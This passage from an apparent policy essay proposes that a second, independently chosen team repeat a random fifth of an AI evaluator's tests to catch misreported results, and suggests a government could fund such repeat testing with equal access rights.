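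Repeat testing would help against several of these problems without requiring a perfectly neutral evaluator. Suppose a second team, chosen by someone else, repeats a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. If the evaluator had misreported ten results, there would be an 89 percent chance that the second team checked at least one of them. The second team could catch exaggerated dangers as well as hidden ones, so people who fear alarmist evaluators and people who fear compliant ones both have a reason to want it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a permanent body to audit the auditors, but a government could start with a small budget for repeating tests, provided the law gave the second team the same access as the first.
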